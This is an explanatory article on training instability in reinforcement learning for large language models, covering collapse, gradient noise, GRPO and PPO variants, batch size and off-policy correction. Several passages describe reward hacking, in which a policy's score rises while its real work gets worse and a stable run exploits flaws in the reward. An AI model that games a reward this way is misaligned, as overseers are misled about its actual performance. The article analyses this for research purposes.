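# Training instability in reinforcement learning for large language models, and whether it is a fundamental barrier to scaling

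## How is a language model trained by reinforcement learning, and what counts as instability?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of existing text. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model writes answers, a scorer grades them, and an optimizer changes the network's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. RL can teach a model a good deal of mathematics and programming, but the training is fragile. A run may improve for hundreds of steps and then lose most of its gains within fifty, it may stop improving, or its score may keep rising while the answers get worse.

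These failures waste more computing time as RL takes up a larger share of training. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, RL used about 5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining, according to figures that Lambert (2026) collected in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*. For Beam, a model from October 2026, RL used more than 1.7 times as many GPU-hours as pretraining. RL's share of the arithmetic is smaller than its share of the hours, because much of the time is spent generating text. So it matters whether engineers can fix the instability run by run, or whether some of it limits how far RL can scale.

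### One training step

The model in training is the *policy*, a rule that gives each next token a probability. One complete answer, or one complete sequence of actions where the task involves tools, is a *rollout*. Two programs run the same network: the *sampler* generates rollouts, and the *trainer* computes updates from them. A step goes like this:

1. The trainer draws a batch of prompts from a dataset.
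2. The sampler generates several rollouts for each prompt, picking each token at random according to the policy's probabilities.
3. A scorer gives each rollout a number, the reward.
4. The trainer turns rewards into *advantages*. An advantage is how much better a rollout scored than one would expect for that prompt.
5. The trainer computes the gradient, the direction in which to move the weights so that rollouts with positive advantages become likelier and rollouts with negative advantages less likely.
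6. The optimizer moves the weights a small distance in that direction.
7. The sampler receives the new weights, and the next round begins.

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports the scale of one such run. Each update of R1-Zero, an early version of the model, used 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, or 512 rollouts in total. The run lasted 10,400 updates and so used over five million rollouts, each of up to 32,768 tokens for most of the run and up to 65,536 near the end. To save time, the sampler generated 8,192 rollouts at once and the trainer split them into 16 updates, so the last update learned from answers the model had generated fifteen updates earlier. Practical systems often do this instead of sampling new rollouts before every update.

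In RL, the policy generates its own training data. If a bad update makes it ramble, the next batch consists of rambling, and training has to recover from that data. In pretraining, the batches come from a fixed corpus of human-written text, so a bad update doesn't change what the model trains on next. This difference explains how a small error can compound in RL, but it does not prove that RL must be unstable.

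### Human feedback and verifiable rewards

The score in step 3 comes from one of two main sources. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), it comes from a reward model, a second network trained on human preferences. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program checks the answer, for example by comparing it with a known solution or by running tests on code.

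RLHF became the standard recipe after *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT. People ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and the policy was trained with those predictions as its reward. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the term RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) for a method that keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function. Two months later, R1-Zero's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training with rule-based rewards alone, without first imitating worked solutions.

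A checking program covers fewer tasks than a reward model, because the answers must be checkable, but it is harder to exploit. DeepSeek's researchers did not use neural reward models to train R1-Zero because they had seen policies exploit them in large runs.

### The policy gradient, and what restrains it

Step 5 rests on one formula, the *policy gradient*:

g = E[ A · ∇ log π(token | context) ]

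Here π is the policy, and π(token | context) is the probability it gives to a token after the text so far. ∇ log π is the direction in weight space that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. A is the advantage, a number that sets the sign and size of the update. E is an average over rollouts that the policy generates. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that ∇ log π gives the direction that makes an action more likely, and A gives how good the action was.

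The logarithm comes from rewriting the gradient of the expected reward. Expected reward is the sum, over all possible answers, of each answer's reward times its probability, and only the probabilities depend on the model's weights. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. There are too many possible answers to sum over, but this substitution lets us estimate the gradient by averaging over sampled answers. It doesn't require differentiating the reward, so the reward can be a pass-or-fail test.

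Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, write the gradients for pretraining and RL in the same form, as a weight multiplied by ∇ log π. In pretraining, the text comes from the corpus and every token has a weight of 1. In RL, the policy generates the text, and the weight can be large or small, positive or negative.

**PPO.** The formula describes small moves from the policy that wrote the rollouts. Taking many steps on one batch breaks that condition, and Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, observed that it often leads to "destructively large policy updates". Their algorithm, PPO, maximizes a clipped objective for each token:

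L = min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

The importance ratio ρ is the token's probability under the trainer's current weights divided by its probability when the sampler drew it. The clip function limits ρ to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is usually 0.2. Suppose a token had probability 0.10 when the sampler drew it. If its advantage is positive, it stops contributing to the gradient once its probability rises above 0.12. If its advantage is negative, it stops contributing once its probability falls below 0.08. Because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, a token with a negative advantage that has become more likely still contributes to the gradient, which pushes its probability back down. A token's probability can still move past the clipping limit because all tokens share the same weights, so updates for other tokens change it too.

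Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks with three random seeds each, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. With ε at 0.2, the average score was 0.82. Without clipping or any other penalty, it was −0.39, worse than acting at random, mostly because of a very bad result on one task. The networks were tiny, so the scores should not be applied to language models, but they do show that the instability is older than language models and that the size of each policy update matters. For the first RL stage of the full R1 model, DeepSeek's researchers set ε to 10, far looser than usual. They warned that a low value cuts off the gradient for many tokens and a high one may destabilize training.

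**GRPO.** PPO normally gets its advantages from a *critic*, a second network that learns to predict the expected reward. The critic is often about as large as the policy. It is also hard to train well when the only reward arrives at the last token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the critic and compares rollouts for the same prompt with one another:

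A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If eight rollouts for one mathematics problem include two correct ones with reward 1 and six wrong ones with reward 0, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8 = 0.1875, so the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. (Software that divides the variance by seven instead of eight gives +1.62 and −0.54.) The eight advantages sum to zero. Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so a wrong step in a rollout that still reaches the correct answer also gets +1.73. Correct rollouts get a larger advantage when they are rarer. If only one of the eight had been correct, its advantage would have been about +2.65. If all eight had scored the same,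 every advantage would be zero and the problem's rewards would not contribute to the policy update.

**The KL penalty.** Clipping limits movement away from the policy that wrote the current batch. It does not stop a long drift made of many small moves. For that, developers subtract a cost for distance from a *reference model*, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before RL:

objective = E[reward] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

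The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the average of log(π / π_ref) over text that the policy generates. It is zero when the two models agree everywhere. If the policy gives a token probability 0.5 and the reference gives it 0.25, that token adds log 2, about 0.69. The coefficient β sets the weight of the KL penalty. Ouyang and colleagues applied the penalty to the reward at each token to keep the policy from over-optimizing the reward model, whereas GRPO puts it directly in the training objective. Practice varies a lot. β was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*, and R1-Zero's training replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the reference followed the policy as it changed.

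Nearly every training dashboard also shows the **entropy** of the next-token distribution, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is H = −Σ p log p, summed over the vocabulary. H is 0 if one token has all the probability, 0.69 if two tokens share it equally, and 2.30 if ten do. Low entropy means that the policy's rollouts are nearly alike, and very high entropy means that they are close to noise.

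### Three ways a run goes wrong

*Collapse* is a sudden and usually lasting loss of performance. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, 2026) counts a run as collapsing at a given step if, within the next 50 updates, the reward drops below half its value at that step and stays below that level for at least 10 updates in a row. By this definition, the paper's four example runs, on models of about four billion parameters, collapsed between roughly step 160 and step 600. The researchers had picked settings that collapse, so the examples don't show how often it happens.

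The *gradient norm*, the overall size of the gradient, often jumps as well. In an ordinary RL run used as a baseline in *RLoop* (2025), the norm stayed manageable for about 600 steps, then jumped above 50, and the run collapsed at around step 750. Monitoring the norm would have given some warning. In a GRPO run from *R³L* (2026), on a text game about household chores, a spike above 400 near step 190 coincided with the start of the collapse.

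Entropy is harder to interpret because it can move in either direction. It rose sharply in all four runs by YSS and colleagues. But in *What Broke & Why*, a book of lessons from runs on one or a few GPUs, Verma (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model learning to fix software bugs whose entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in about 30 steps. Its outputs shrank to about four tokens, though the job kept running. A collapse also doesn't always repeat. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) includes a run in which a small Gemma 4 model's accuracy fell to zero as its loss and gradient spiked, but a rerun with the same seeds went fine. This makes causes hard to identify, because one healthy run after a change of settings is weak evidence that the change fixed the problem.

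In *stagnation*, the score stops rising but nothing looks broken. Over five further versions, Verma eliminated the collapse in the bug-fixing run. The last version remained stable until it ended at step 146, but its average reward was 0.181, compared with 0.196 at step 16. Only about 5% of rollouts passed any test, so there was very little success to reinforce. Partial credit for activity such as running commands gave the trainer a gradient, but following it produced more activity, not repaired code. One run can also show both failures, as the GRPO run in *R³L* did when it levelled off at a reward of about 0.4 before collapsing.

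*A rising score with worsening work* can be detected only with a separate measure, such as a held-out test that is not used in training, because the reward curve does not show the decline. Verma reports a case in which reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. A large part of this problem is usually called reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not want.

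Of the three, only collapse is instability in the narrow sense, which also includes smaller spikes and swings from which a run recovers. A run may be stable even if it stagnates or if its score rises while the work gets worse. In the latter case, the training may be optimizing a flawed target very effectively. The three still belong in one discussion because the same settings affect all of them and fixing one can expose another, as happened in Verma's bug-fixing runs.

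### Three meanings of "barrier"

Whether instability is a barrier to scaling depends on what the barrier is supposed to stop.

It could be that *runs cannot be kept going* past some size or length because they collapse whatever the engineers do. This is the easiest version to test, since every long and healthy run counts against it. Examples include R1-Zero's 10,400 updates and Beam's four weeks of RL on about 10,500 GPUs, with more than 100 million rollouts. Lambert calls RL at the frontier "mostly an engineering, stability, and throughput problem", which roughly fits the view that collapse is expensive but fixable.

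The barrier could instead be that *more compute stops helping*. Runs don't collapse, but performance on new problems levels off, and adding compute improves it almost not at all. A single flat curve can't establish this. Verma's run used a 14-billion-parameter model and roughly 280 training tasks, and it might have improved further with a stronger model, more tasks or a better reward. The claim needs evidence about how performance grows with compute when the model, tasks and reward are all good.

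Another possibility is that *more compute improves the wrong thing*. The policy keeps earning higher scores, but the score becomes a worse measure of how well it does the work people wanted. Better stability would not fix this and could make it worse, because a run that doesn't break down gives the policy more time to exploit flaws in the reward.

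## Why is the learning signal so noisy, and how is the noise reduced?

A model may write 10,000 tokens to solve a math problem and receive a single reward of 1 or 0. GRPO gives every token in the response the same advantage, so only a comparison across many rollouts can show which tokens mattered. With too few rollouts, the gradient estimate is mostly noise.

Suppose that only one of the 10,000 tokens affected the outcome. The other 9,999 still add their terms, A · ∇ log π, to the gradient. Because those tokens have nothing to do with the reward, their terms average out to zero over many rollouts, but in any single rollout they are not zero and add only noise. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) give a general bound in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, a Scale AI study. If the reward lies between 0 and 1, and the average squared size of ∇ log π is at most C for each token, then the variance V of the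 gradient from one rollout of H tokens is at most C · H.

A bound is only a ceiling, so they also measured the noise in small control tasks that give one reward at the end. They divided V by the squared length of the average gradient to get a *noise scale*, ν. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, ν rose from 144 for episodes of 5 actions to 4,032 for episodes of 200. The noise scale predicts how well the gradient from a batch of B rollouts lines up with the true one:

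expected cosine ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

A cosine of 1 means the two directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. The constant c is 1 if the estimate is right on average and lower if it is biased. With c = 1, reaching a cosine of 0.9 requires a batch of about 4.3ν, or roughly 600 rollouts for the 5-action task and 17,000 for the 200-action task.

### Subtracting a baseline

The easiest way to reduce the noise is to subtract the expected reward, called the *baseline*, from each reward. For example, suppose a policy with one adjustable weight picks a correct or a wrong answer with probability 0.5 each. In the simplest such model, ∇ log π is +0.5 for the correct answer and −0.5 for the wrong one. With raw rewards of 1 and 0, a correct answer contributes 0.5 to the gradient and a wrong one contributes 0, for an average of 0.25. With a baseline of 0.5, the advantages (reward minus baseline)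 are +0.5 and −0.5, and both answers contribute exactly 0.25, so the average stays the same and the variance falls to zero. In a real model, a baseline removes only part of the noise, because the model has billions of weights and two correct rollouts differ in nearly all their tokens.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, spell out why the average stays the same. For a given context, the baseline b is a constant, and the term it adds to the expected gradient is

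b · Σ π ∇ log π = b · Σ ∇π = b · ∇(Σ π) = b · ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities of all possible next tokens always sum to 1. The proof needs b not to depend on the token that the policy is about to pick, and it needs the tokens to come from the current policy. If an older version wrote them, importance ratios have to correct the average, and those ratios bring variance of their own.

GRPO's baseline, the group mean, slightly violates the first condition because it includes each rollout's own reward. In a group of eight rollouts, subtracting the mean of all eight rewards gives exactly 7/8 of the result of subtracting the mean of the other seven, so the expected gradient shrinks slightly but keeps its direction.

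### Prompts that teach nothing

A GRPO group provides no learning signal if its rollouts all pass or all fail. How often that happens depends on p, the chance that one rollout passes. With p = 1% and 16 rollouts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99¹⁶, or about 85%. At p = 50%, the chance that all 16 pass or all 16 fail is about 1 in 33,000.

Even among groups with mixed results, the size of the signal varies. If k of G rollouts pass, the centered rewards give a gradient of

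[k(G − k) / G²] · (average ∇ log π of the passes − average ∇ log π of the failures)

The factor in square brackets is the variance of the group's rewards. In large groups it approaches p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 50% and 0.0099 at p = 1%. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, and *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the factor then becomes the standard deviation itself, √(k(G − k)) / G. In a group of 16 this is 0.5 with eight passes and 0.24 with one. A single pass gets a large advantage, about +3.9, but because it is the only pass, the prompt's overall effect on the policy is about half as large as with eight.

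Developers therefore choose prompts by difficulty. The simplest way is to test the model before training and drop the problems it always or never solves. But the right set changes as the policy improves. More groups are entirely correct, so each batch has fewer useful prompts and the gradient gets noisier. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, addresses this with *dynamic sampling*, which keeps generating groups during the run and discards those in which every rollout has the same result, until the batch is full. Adding dynamic sampling raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's AIME 2024 score from 42 to 50, the largest gain from any part of the recipe. *DAPO* added the parts one after another, so some of that gain may depend on the parts already in place.

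Discarded rollouts still use compute. At a pass rate of 1%, the sampler has to generate nearly seven groups of 16, on average, to keep one. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling increased computing time per step by over 25% and held accuracy back after its peak at around step 75. The accuracy finding is less convincing than the compute finding, because the paper's explanation is that filtering can remove a prompt's correct responses and leave the inferior ones, whereas DAPO keeps or drops whole groups.

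A better objection, raised in *Reinforce-Ada* (2025), is that dynamic sampling discards hard problems and so steers training toward those of medium difficulty. This may limit progress on problems at the edge of the model's ability. The paper instead gives harder prompts more rollouts, which helps until successes become too rare. At a success rate of p = 1%, it takes 69 rollouts to have an even chance of seeing at least one success, and at p = 0.01% it takes about 6,900.

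### Two biases in GRPO

Averaging over more rollouts reduces noise but not bias. Liu, Chen and colleagues identified two biases in GRPO's formula, each caused by a division.

GRPO divides each rollout's contribution by its length. With an advantage of −1, a wrong answer of 100 tokens gets a push of −0.01 per token, but one of 1,000 tokens gets only −0.001. Training therefore favors longer answers among the wrong ones and shorter answers among the correct ones. The researchers found the same division in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, although PPO's published formula does not contain it.

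GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is small when a question is very easy or very hard. Those questions therefore get more weight than they would if the objective were simply to maximize the success rate. This isn't obviously a mistake, because the division amounts to maximizing a different function of the success rate (the arcsine of its square root), and the extra weight on hard questions may be useful. The division is riskier when rewards are continuous, because trivial differences within one group are scaled up to the same size as the differences in any other group.

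The correction, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), drops both divisions and uses a constant in place of the length. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, GRPO's answers kept getting longer even as the reward leveled off. Dr. GRPO avoided this growth, and its wrong answers on the test problems were much shorter at similar accuracy. Liu and colleagues argue that the length bias may also explain some of the steady growth in R1-Zero's answers during training, which many people took as a sign of deeper reasoning. DAPO addresses the length problem by instead averaging over all the tokens in a group at once, which added just one point on AIME 2024 but made training steadier.

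### When is a critic worth its cost?

The group mean is one number for the whole rollout, whereas a critic predicts the expected reward at every token, so in principle it can do better. If its prediction falls from 0.6 to 0.2 after a bad step, that step can get a negative advantage even when the rollout ends in success. Using the critic's later predictions in place of the final result is called *bootstrapping*. It lowers the variance, but any systematic error in the critic biases the gradient.

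So a critic should help most when batches are small and noise is the main problem, and less as batches grow. Wei and colleagues tested this by comparing GRPO with PPO at three levels of reliance on the critic, in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. In long rollouts, the final result's direct share of the weight in the first token's advantage ranges from almost none when PPO relies most on the critic to about half when it relies least. The table gives the batch size, in rollouts, at which GRPO caught up with PPO.

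| Task | Against PPO with heavy reliance on the critic | Against PPO with light reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 actions | GRPO ahead from 4 | GRPO ahead from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 actions | GRPO ahead from 256 | GRPO ahead from 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 actions | GRPO ahead at 65,536 | tie at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 actions | GRPO ahead from 16 | GRPO ahead from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 actions | GRPO ahead from 4,096 | PPO still ahead at 65,536 |
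| HalfCheetah, 200 actions | PPO's lead ends at 256 | PPO still ahead at 65,536 |
| Mathematics, up to 4,096 tokens | GRPO ahead from 1,024 | PPO's lead ends at 256 |
| Terminal agent, up to 65,536 tokens | not tested | tie at 2,048 |

On mathematics, with a 3-billion-parameter model, the best version of PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 points at batch sizes of 4 and 16. With a 4-billion-parameter terminal agent, which carries out tasks by typing commands, PPO did up to 5.9 points better at batch sizes of 128 and 512. At 2,048, the methods were within 0.6 points of each other.

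The critic also takes computing time. For the terminal agent, PPO with 128 rollouts per batch matched GRPO with 512 and used an estimated 91 GPU-hours, compared with GRPO's 342. At 2,048 rollouts, GRPO reached the same score with 18–29% less compute than PPO. A laboratory therefore has good reason to train a critic if its budget is small or its rollouts are very expensive, but mostly not if it can run huge batches.

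The control results come from five random seeds per setting, and the terminal results come from one. The critics also received information that the policy did not, such as reference solutions or the hidden tests, which some tasks lack. Still, the results agree in direction with an earlier study of classical control tasks, *Learning Without Critics?*, which found that methods without a critic did worse than PPO on all but short tasks.

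### One rollout per prompt

Groups have a practical drawback in agent training. One attempt at fixing a bug may take two minutes and another an hour, and GRPO can't compute any of the group's advantages until the slowest attempt finishes. By then the policy may have changed, making the earlier rollouts out of date.

Groups may also be statistically wasteful, but this is less clear. With N rollouts spread over P prompts, the variance of the gradient is roughly W/N + S/P, where W measures how much rollouts of the same prompt differ and S measures how much prompts differ from one another. For a fixed N, using more prompts with fewer rollouts each lowers S/P without changing W/N. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) therefore argues for using as many different prompts as possible. But *Critical Batch Size for LLM Policy Optimization* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues) found that W dominates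 in its experiments, so the variance depends mainly on the total number of rollouts. If that holds generally, the main benefit of giving up groups is that training doesn't have to wait for all of a group's rollouts to finish.

Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, used one rollout per prompt and brought back the critic, since a single rollout has no group to compare with. To get the critic to work, they pretrained it on a large dataset, updated it twice for every policy update, and froze its attention layers, where the gradients were unstable. They also skipped tool output when assigning credit, because the model did not write it.

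On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, with 128 rollouts per batch for both methods, the single-rollout method scored 97.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 93.5% for GRPO. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, it scored 29.8%, compared with 27.0%. Both methods used a new, stricter clipping rule. GRPO collapsed at around step 160 without that rule but trained stably with it, so the stability came from the clipping, and the single rollouts added accuracy. The experiment used a small batch on long tasks, conditions in which the Scale AI results suggest a critic would perform better. Z.ai used the single-rollout method to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

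The quality of the baseline made a big difference. When Hou and colleagues replaced the critic with the average of each prompt's last eight rewards, the AIME score fell to 79.8%. Still, single rollouts may not need a critic. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) reports that a method with neither groups nor a critic scales to long runs and large models.

### A few tokens with outsized gradients

Some of the noise is concentrated in very few tokens. In *STAPO*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) trace late collapse to what they call *spurious tokens*, which make up about 0.01% of all tokens. The policy gave these tokens a very low probability and was confident in a different choice, but random sampling selected them anyway. If the rollout still reaches the correct answer, a spurious token receives the same positive advantage as the other tokens.

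An unlikely token also gets a much larger update. The squared length of a token's gradient, measured at the model's output layer, is proportional to 1 − 2π + Σπ², where π is the token's probability and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the policy gives one token a probability of 0.99. The expression is about 0.0001 if the policy draws that token and about 1.98 if it draws one with a probability of 0.001, so the unlikely token's gradient is more than a hundred times as long. The formula comes from *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which had already shown that unlikely tokens dominate updates in this way.

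STAPO leaves such tokens out of the update. It ignores a token if its advantage is positive, its probability is below 0.002, and the entropy at that position is in the lowest 75% for such unlikely tokens. The entropy condition protects useful exploration. When the researchers masked every unlikely token in correct answers, the policy's entropy collapsed and performance got worse.

On a 14-billion-parameter model, STAPO averaged 67.8% over six mathematics benchmarks, against 61.5% for the best alternative, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model held its accuracy past 3,000 steps. STAPO's lead on the larger model shrank to about one point when the models were tested with a sampling setting that cuts off unlikely tokens. This suggests that much of the damage in the other models was a tendency to draw bad tokens, which a sampling setting can largely suppress. Spurious tokens also can't explain all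 instability. In the same comparison, two of the other methods drifted toward very high entropy, as the theory predicts, but plain GRPO's entropy fell and its outputs became less varied. All the evidence comes from Qwen models on mathematics.

### What larger batches buy

Averaging over B rollouts divides the variance by B, so the noise falls as 1/√B, and halving it takes four times as many rollouts. In the Tencent study *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how large the batch can get before adding more rollouts stops being worthwhile. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model with GRPO on fixed hardware until it reached 77% on two AIME competitions, and raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size.

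As the batch size B grew from 512 to 8,192 rollouts, the size of the gradient fell almost exactly as 1/√B, as expected when the gradient is mostly noise. Going from 1,024 to 8,192 rollouts per batch cut the number of updates from 120 to 15. The total number of rollouts stayed at about 123,000, but the run took 8.4 hours instead of 11.9 because GPUs generate text more efficiently when they work on many rollouts at once. With 16,384 rollouts per batch, the run needed 60% more rollouts in total and took 14.7 hours. The learning rate mattered as much as the batch size. Doubling the batch from 1,024 without changing the learning rate meant that the model needed 67% more rollouts and 16.9 hours.

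In this range, larger batches reduce the noise with almost no extra compute. Past it, each further reduction takes more compute than it is worth. Larger batches do not correct the bias in a gradient, and they help only slowly with problems the policy almost never solves.

Noise could greatly increase the compute needed to train on long tasks. In the control experiments, episodes 40 times as long had a noise scale 28 to 41 times as large, so the noise scale grew roughly in proportion to length. If language models behave the same way, which nobody has measured directly, a task ten times as long needs about ten times as many rollouts for an equally accurate update. Each rollout is also ten times as long, so the update takes about a hundred times as many tokens. A critic or rewards for intermediate steps can reduce the number of tokens needed.

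## What goes wrong when a model learns from answers written by an older version of itself?

In the simplest setup, the sampler and the trainer take turns, so one slow rollout holds up the whole batch as well as its own group. Fu, Gao and colleagues' slides on *AReaL* (2025) give the example of a batch in which most answers take ten minutes and one takes two hours, so most of the GPUs do nothing for nearly two hours. More GPUs wouldn't shorten the wait, since the sampler has to write the two-hour answer one token at a time. *AReaL* instead runs both programs all the time, each on its own GPUs.

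Running both programs at once cut the training time of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 41.0 hours to 14.8 on the same number of GPUs. Its score on AIME 2024 barely changed, from 42.0% to 42.2%. Training time fell less for a 32-billion-parameter coding model, from 51.1 hours to 31.1.

*Policy lag* is the number of updates between the version of the model that wrote a rollout and the version that learns from it. If the sampler starts an answer with version 100 and the trainer has reached version 104 when it uses that answer, the lag is 4. Part of the lag builds up while the sampler is writing, and part while the finished rollout waits in a queue. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) uses this distinction to decide which rollouts to discard. Synchronous runs also have lag if they split a large batch into several updates, as R1-Zero's training did.

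In AReaL, a single answer can come from several versions of the model. When new weights arrive, the sampler stops mid-answer, loads them, recomputes its stored calculations for the text so far, and carries on. This raised generation speed by 12% to 17%. The system described in *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead lets each sampler finish its current small batch before loading new weights, which avoids recomputation and mixed answers. AReaL also caps the lag by not starting new rollouts when too many are already ahead of the trainer.

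### The exact correction, and why it fails

The policy gradient needs answers from the current policy, and an older version writes some of them too often and others too rarely. *Importance sampling* corrects this by reweighting. Let μ be the policy that wrote the answers, π the current policy, and R(y) the reward for answer y. Then

E over π of R(y) = Σ π(y) R(y) = Σ μ(y) · [π(y) / μ(y)] · R(y) = E over μ of w(y) R(y)

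where w(y) = π(y) / μ(y) is the importance ratio of the whole answer. Suppose the older version solves a problem 20% of the time and the current one 40% of the time. Correct answers get a ratio of 0.4 / 0.2 = 2 and wrong ones get 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. The weighted average reward over the old answers is 0.2 × 2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.75 × 0 = 0.4, which is the current success rate. The same weight corrects the gradient, which becomes the average over μ of w · A · ∇ log π(y).

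The correction is exact for any lag, as long as the old policy could have written everything the current one can. But the probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so w is a product too:

w = ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρ_T

If each token's ratio ρ is 1.001, a 10,000-token answer has a ratio of 1.001¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 22,000, and would outweigh everything else in its batch. If each token's ratio is 0.999, the answer's ratio is about 1/22,000.

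In real answers some ratios are above 1 and others below, so they partly cancel, but not enough. A standard way to measure the problem is the *effective sample size*, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each rollout. It is the number of equally weighted rollouts that would give about the same noise. Four rollouts with weights of 1 have an effective sample size of 4, while four with weights of 10, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have one of 1.06. If the logarithms of the token ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.01, then over 10,000 tokens log w has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. If log w also roughly follows a bell curve, the effective sample size is e⁻¹, or 37%, of the batch. Doubling the standard deviation per token to 0.02 reduces it to e⁻⁴, or 1.8%, which for a batch of 512 rollouts is a drop from 188 to 9.

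In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics at a lag of 10 updates, with importance ratios computed over whole answers. The effective sample size fell first. Then the divergence between the policy being trained and the older one that wrote the answers rose sharply, and reward and accuracy dropped sharply.

### The first-order approximation

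The usual solution, used in PPO and GRPO, is to weight each token by its own ratio alone. A token's ratio is rarely far from 1, so the variance stays low. But the gradient is biased, because a token's own ratio doesn't account for how likely the current policy is to write the text before it, or the text after it that helped earn the reward. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes using the product of the ratios up to and including the current token. This corrects for the earlier text with less variance than the full product. It can't correct for the later text, though, so some bias should remain when there is only one reward at the end.

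Why does the token-level version work at all, if it is biased? Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, answer that it is a first-order approximation to the exact objective. Write each token's ratio as 1 + δ, where δ is small. Then

w = (1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂) … (1 + δ_T) ≈ 1 + δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_T

The approximation drops every product of two or more δs. This leaves a sum with one term per token, and its gradient, weighted by the reward, is the gradient of the token-level objective. When π equals μ, the exact and approximate gradients are identical.

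In the worst case, all the tokens shift the same way. If every δ is 0.00001, a 10,000-token answer has an exact ratio of 1.105, and the approximation gives 1.100. If every δ is 0.001, the exact ratio is about 22,000, and the approximation gives 11. A per-token ratio of 1.001 is far inside PPO's usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2, so the approximation can fail badly before clipping affects any token.

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derived the exact error and an upper bound on it. For rewards of at most 1, the error is at most 2T(T − 1)D², where T is the maximum answer length in tokens and D is the largest total variation distance at any token (half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' probabilities). If answers get twice as long, D has to be half as large to give the same guarantee. This is too strict to use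 as a working limit on D, because keeping the error below 0.1 at 10,000 tokens would require D below about 0.00002.

Zheng and colleagues also split each token's ratio into two factors: the change in the policy since it wrote the answer, and the numerical mismatch between sampler and trainer, which exists even at zero lag. They tested the argument on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, using hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours. With no lag, the plain policy gradient with token ratios was the most stable method. When they introduced lag by splitting each batch into two or four updates, runs collapsed early unless they used both clipping and routing replay, which makes the trainer reuse earlier choices of sub-networks. The runs that stayed stable reached about the same peak performance with lag as without it.

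### What to do with a large ratio

Most remedies reduce variance but introduce some bias. They differ in what they limit and how they handle anything that exceeds the limit.

| Method | What it limits | What it does above the limit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO clipping | Each token's ratio | Drops the token's gradient if the update would push the ratio further out | Rare tokens reach the limit after tiny changes |
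| Truncated importance sampling | The ratio of a token or a whole rollout | Caps the weight, for example at 5 or 8 | Biased, and does not stop the policy from moving further |
| Masked importance sampling | The ratio of a token or a whole rollout | Discards the token or rollout | Can discard most of the data |
| CISPO | Each token's ratio | Caps the weight but keeps the gradient of every token | Does not stop the policy from moving further |
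| GSPO | The geometric mean of a rollout's token ratios | Drops the whole rollout's gradient if the update would push the mean further out | Averaging can hide a few very large ratios |
| Decoupled PPO (AReaL) | Each token's ratio to a recent version of the policy | Drops the token's gradient, as PPO does | Needs a third set of probabilities |
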